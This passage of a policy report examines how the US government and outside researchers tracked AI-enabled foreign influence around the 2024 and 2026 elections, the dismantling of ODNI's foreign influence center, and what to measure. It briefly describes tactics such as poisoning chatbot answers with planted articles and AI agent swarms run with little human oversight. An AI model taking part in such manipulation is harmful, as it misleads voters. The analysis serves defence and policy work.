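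These results suggest that Facebook's label on the Georgia video was more effective than the statement that made the label possible. Everyone who watches the video can see the label, but a press release mostly reaches people who follow the news, many of whom may never have seen the video.

General warnings have a worse record. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that voters who were warned about deepfakes tended to think real political videos were fake too. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes two similar earlier studies in which warnings made viewers more skeptical of both real and deepfake videos.

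The tone of a general warning may matter too. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, tested two messages about disinformation on Americans, and only one increased support for heavy restrictions on online speech. The center's message that AI had not revolutionized influence operations was fairly calm, so it may have done less harm than a more alarming one, though this is a guess that nobody has tested.

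Even successfully debunking a deepfake may not undo all the damage. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who realized the videos were fake. The damage mostly faded within a week, so a smear released in the last days of a campaign could still hurt a candidate after voters know it is false.

### The dispute over the center

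It is hard to find a policy that the warnings changed. The strongest federal measures during the election campaign, such as the domain seizures and the charges against two RT employees, came from criminal investigations. In November 2024, the Congressional Research Service was still suggesting that Congress ask whether any metrics existed for judging the notification process.

The Trump administration then cut back most of the federal work on foreign influence. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. The administration also made deep cuts at CISA, and in April the State Department said it had closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, Newsday (2025) reported. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a plan to shrink ODNI that included dismantling the center.

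ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gives two main reasons. The first is that the center was redundant, because parts of the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center already monitored foreign efforts to influence Americans. The second is that the Biden administration had used the center and its predecessors to justify censorship.

The main example of censorship is from October 2020. According to the fact sheet, the Election Threats Executive coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop, shortly before Twitter removed the story. Donald Trump was president at the time, and the center did not open until almost two years later, so the example cannot show that the Biden administration used the center to censor anyone. The fact sheet also alleges a multi-year relationship with social media companies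 that "may have been used to weaponize intelligence against Americans", but includes no documents or examples from 2024.

The public record of 2024 gives the charge little support. The joint statements did not ask platforms to remove anything, and the public request to take down the Georgia video came from Raffensperger, a state official. The concern still has some basis. The American whose account first shared the Georgia video on X told CNN that a pro-Kremlin propagandist had paid him $100 to post it, so a federal statement about a Russian fake could also affect what happened to an American's post. The private notices remain secret, so outsiders cannot check what the center told companies.

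Emerson Brooking of DFRLab responded to the charge of redundancy by saying that the center "was supposed to solve for redundancy". He said someone had to compare the agencies' assessments and notify decision-makers, work he called "both important and extremely boring". The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group that tracks foreign interference, described the center as the last federal body dedicated to the task and its loss as a gift to America's adversaries. Neither identified an operation that the government had missed as a result, though it was too early to do so. But having several agencies monitor the same threat is a reason to have a coordinator, and Brooking's argument fits the center's legal role as the primary organization for integrating this intelligence.

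The fact sheet uses the word "refocusing" rather than "closing" for the change to the center. The law does not allow the director to terminate the center before the end of 2028. Brooking said that Gabbard was terminating it "in all but name". Gabbard estimated that the change would save at least $7 million a year, about 1% of the $700 million she expected the whole plan to save.

The center's core functions were to move to the National Intelligence Council and to ODNI's Mission Integration directorate, which coordinates work across the agencies. The plan for the National Counterintelligence and Security Center is harder to reconcile with the redundancy argument. The fact sheet lists it among the bodies already monitoring foreign influence, but gives its future priorities as security clearances, counterintelligence threats and leak investigations. The fact sheet also does not assign anyone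 to run the notification process.

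## Monitoring AI-enabled influence after the center closed

The 2026 midterms were the first national election after ODNI dismantled the center. Comparing them with 2024 is not a controlled test, because midterms draw less foreign effort than presidential elections and AI tools had improved in the two years between. American campaigns also spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. And because the government published much less about foreign operations, a shorter list of known operations would not mean that there were fewer of them.

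### Who kept watch

For months it was unclear whether anyone held the post of Election Threats Executive. Defense One's *ODNI assigns two to coordinate spy agencies on election security* (2026) then reported that Dave Mastro of the National Intelligence Council and James Cangialosi, deputy director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, would share the work. An ODNI spokesperson said the office was giving briefings "on par with" those of earlier election years. But the intelligence agencies left foreign threats to elections out of their annual assessment of worldwide threats for the first time in nearly a decade.

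A classified report to Congress on threats to the midterms was due in May, but the administration delivered it months late, Matishak reported in September. Officials planned two more classified reports before the vote but no public warnings. In 2024, the agencies sometimes issued more than one public statement a week.

Officials also indicated that the spread of AI tools had led a wider variety of actors to run influence campaigns. They mentioned Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports, and other groups with fewer resources. This claim goes beyond the 2024 statements, which were mostly about how AI helped Russia, Iran and China do what they already did. Like those statements, it included no numbers or examples that an outsider could check.

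The public heard about the agencies' other findings from newspapers and two Democratic lawmakers. The New York Times reported on September 18 that the agencies had concluded the Kremlin had authorized a new online campaign, which officials thought was less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones (NV, 2026, *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms*). On October 21, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees, told reporters about a newer classified assessment. Himes said that China, Iran and North Korea were active too, and both men said no country was trying to tamper with votes (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*).

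Exposing individual fakes was left to outsiders, including journalists, Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, the research companies Graphika and Alethea, and Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots.

### Two Russian operations

On October 20, an X account opened in September posted two videos making a baseless accusation against the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Clemson's Darren Linvill and several research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516. Graphika's analysts thought the operation probably used AI to make them, and Linvill said it typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces.

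NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traces how the videos spread. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists. One video drew about 857,000 views in 24 hours, according to Alethea. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large accounts, and the other two had taken down their posts.

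Storm-1516 could now distribute AI-altered videos through the channels it had used for staged ones in 2024, but the altered videos did not spread more widely. Its video about Tim Walz had drawn several times as many views in its first day. The comparison is rough because a vice-presidential candidate attracts more attention than a Senate candidate.

The other operation, Matryoshka, looked more impressive in theory. Bot Blocker named it after the Russian nesting doll because its accounts hide behind one another. They pose as ordinary people, news outlets or think tanks, and post identical material on several platforms at once. Bot Blocker gave journalists 16 Matryoshka videos, which carried CNN's logo and showed celebrities apparently telling Americans not to vote for Democrats, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms*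 (2026).

These deepfakes could gain up to 200,000 views in their first hour, but then the count stopped moving, and the posts got almost no likes or reposts. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) takes these details from Bloomberg, whose reporters concluded that bots were inflating the figures. Posts with real readers usually gain views more gradually and draw some responses, so this pattern suggests that someone bought the views.

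Fake engagement is easy to buy. NATO StratCom COE, a research center in Latvia that studies online manipulation, tested this on seven platforms and got more than 100,000 fake engagements from over 30,000 fake accounts. It found that they were still cheap.

But some Matryoshka posts deserve attention. In February 2025, its fake video about the US Agency for International Development passed 13 million views after Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. reposted it, as The Insider reported in *Fake video about USAID shutdown shared by Elon Musk*. Who shares a video can therefore matter more than its early view count. Storm-1516's video also deserves attention. Bots shared it first and may account for some of its 857,000 views, but the three large accounts could bring it to real people.

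### After the vote

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the candidate in Texas won his race. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) states its conclusion in its title, but experts told the broadcaster that the real harm may have been deeper division and lost trust. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the campaigns' own AI ads. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of those ads, according to Deck, and Republicans lost heavily.

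No large effect was obvious, but the election results are weak evidence about persuasion. A candidate can win by less than he would have without the fakes, and a party can lose for reasons that outweigh any effect of its ads. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026), which draws on an interview with Jessica Brandt, the center's former director, makes the general point that too many things influence voters to isolate the effect of one operation.

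The evidence on disruption is slightly better. Open Measures, a company that monitors social media, saw many rumors of election fraud but no disruptive activity offline. Its *After the Vote* reports that the rumors faded after Trump said he was willing to accept the results. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that a domestic politician influenced the rumors more than any foreign operation did.

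### What to measure

Five measurements would help show whether AI has made a new kind of operation possible or sharply increased operations' real reach. Either change would justify the word "revolutionize", which the agencies did not define.

#### Use of open-weight models

Where an influence operation runs its AI model determines how much of the activity AI companies can see. To find an operation that runs a downloaded model on its own server, a monitor would need intelligence, seized computers, or traces like the notes that DC Weekly's operators left in their articles.

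Officials' remark about Hezbollah and smaller groups makes this measurement more urgent. More groups trying AI is still consistent with the judgment that it is an accelerant. That judgment would be wrong if groups with little money and few English speakers used these models to sustain campaigns that reached audiences as large as Storm-1516's.

#### Output per operation

A monitor should compare the amount of usable material an operation produces with the people and money it needs. Even an increase far larger than DC Weekly's would be acceleration if the operators used the articles as before.

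In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned that groups of AI agents could run influence operations with little human oversight. These agents would keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate toward a shared goal and adapt to how people respond. They could make a fringe opinion look widely held. They would also be hard to catch, because researchers often find networks by looking for accounts that post the same thing, and each agent could write something different.

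The Russian operations that researchers exposed in 2026 do not fit this forecast. Matryoshka's bots still posted identical material, and Linvill described Russia's methods as consistent with earlier years. A network of thousands of AI agents, run by a handful of staff, that kept up conversations with real voters for months would overturn the judgment that AI is an accelerant, even if no one yet knew whether it had changed any votes.

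#### Real reach

Platforms have the best data on a post's reach because they can estimate how many of the accounts that saw it belong to real people. Outsiders can compare a post's views with its likes, replies and shares, and check whether established accounts shared it.

The fairest test of whether AI increases reach would compare AI-made videos with staged ones that the same accounts promoted at about the same time. If the AI-made videos repeatedly reached several times as many real people, AI would be changing reach as well as production, and "accelerant" would understate its effect. A single popular AI fake would not be enough evidence, because Musk's repost could explain 13 million views whether or not the video involved AI.

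#### Persuasion

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade voters comes from two papers published in December 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement about it. The most persuasive setup shifted agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did, and a small open-weight model trained this way could roughly match GPT-4o, a leading commercial model. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

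*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a paper by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, tested whether conversations with AI models could change voters' views of real candidates. In the United States, 2,306 people talked with a model that argued for Harris or Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for video ads. Experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles found shifts of about 10 points among voters who had favored the opposing candidate.

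These are large effects for political persuasion. But the researchers paid people to take part, while a foreign actor has to find voters who will talk to its chatbot for several minutes without being paid. Those who agree may already share the actor's views. If an operation could draw one voter in a thousand into a conversation and shift each by 4 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.004 points.

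Foreign actors may also have goals other than changing minds. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," Linvill told NPR, adding that an operation can reinforce what people already believe. Alethea's founder, Lisa Kaplan, thought the late fakes were meant to affect turnout by stirring anger or fear. A monitor should therefore ask people whether they intend to vote as well as whom they support.

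To overturn the judgment that AI is an accelerant, a field study would have to find that a foreign operation had drawn large numbers of voters into such conversations and swayed them more than its ordinary posts did, since personal persuasion on that scale would be a new kind of operation.

#### Manipulation of chatbots' answers

A foreign actor could reach an existing audience by influencing the chatbots people use, for example by filling the web with false articles in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. The audience for election answers is still fairly small. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of US adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

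An audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that chatbot answers about who may vote, and when, where and how to do so, were mostly accurate, at about 92% to 95%. Accuracy was lower in Spanish, which deserves particular attention because Iran aimed AI-assisted material at Spanish speakers in 2024.

Chatbots make mistakes without foreign manipulation, so a wrong answer is not evidence of it. A monitor would have to ask the same questions regularly, in several languages, and trace the errors to their sources. The judgment that AI is only an accelerant would no longer hold if several major chatbots regularly gave large numbers of voters claims that a foreign government had planted. That government would then reach voters through a source they had chosen to consult, without having to build its own audience.

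### Who should do the monitoring

No single institution is well placed to make all five measurements. Intelligence agencies have the best chance of finding a model on a private server. Platforms know the most about reach, while academic researchers can test persuasion and audit chatbots. Choosing between institutions mostly means deciding who combines these findings and who tells the public.

#### A restored center

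A restored center would have access to intelligence from every agency, and state officials and the public would know whom to ask. It would cost little, judging by how little Gabbard expected to save by dismantling it. The law still provides for the center, so a future director could probably rebuild it without waiting for Congress. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) argues that the loss of staff and resources at several agencies left the government underprepared.

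The main risk is political misuse. Republicans feared that the center would suppress conservatives' speech, as The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to election threats* notes. Democrats feared that Trump would allege foreign interference in the 2026 midterms, and CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026) describes how they prepared. In July he had warned in a televised address that voting systems were vulnerable to foreign attack, but the Chinese actions he cited involved voter rolls that China had acquired legally, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

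Both fears are reasonable, because the center would answer to a director whom the president appoints. An administration could use the center's reputation to support a false claim, or stop it from publishing a true one. It would help to have rules that let career officials decide what to publish and require them to give their evidence and confidence level, brief both parties at the same time, and leave decisions about posts to the platforms. An administration might still ignore those rules.

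#### Work spread across agencies

The 2026 arrangement avoids the cost of a separate office and leaves analysts inside agencies that already collect the intelligence. It did eventually keep Congress informed. Himes and Warner reported better access under Jay Clayton, who was intelligence chief by October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*).

The late report and the months of doubt about who was in charge are to be expected when no one is clearly responsible for a job, though they may have had other causes. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker ties between the federal government and its state and industry partners. Three state election officials said CISA had stopped providing election-focused cybersecurity support, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling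 to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*.

The agencies' silence also creates a political risk. In October, two Democrats were the main named sources for the news that Russia was targeting Democrats. They may have described the assessment accurately, but many Republicans had an obvious reason to discount their account. The agencies could fix this by publishing joint updates on a fixed schedule, as they did in 2024, without restoring the center.

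#### Companies and independent researchers

Outsiders work quickly, as they did in 2024. They also lack the government's power over speech, so relying on them reduces the risk of official censorship.

But they usually rely on a video's style and the accounts that spread it, which another actor could imitate. Companies also choose what to disclose. AI developers benefit from reassuring findings, while threat intelligence companies benefit from alarming ones. Several research groups may agree because they study the same public posts.

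Researchers' access to data depends largely on the platforms. X ended free access to its data feed in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Without such data, researchers can still identify a fake but have much more trouble finding out how many real people saw it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to some internal data, but the United States has no equivalent law.
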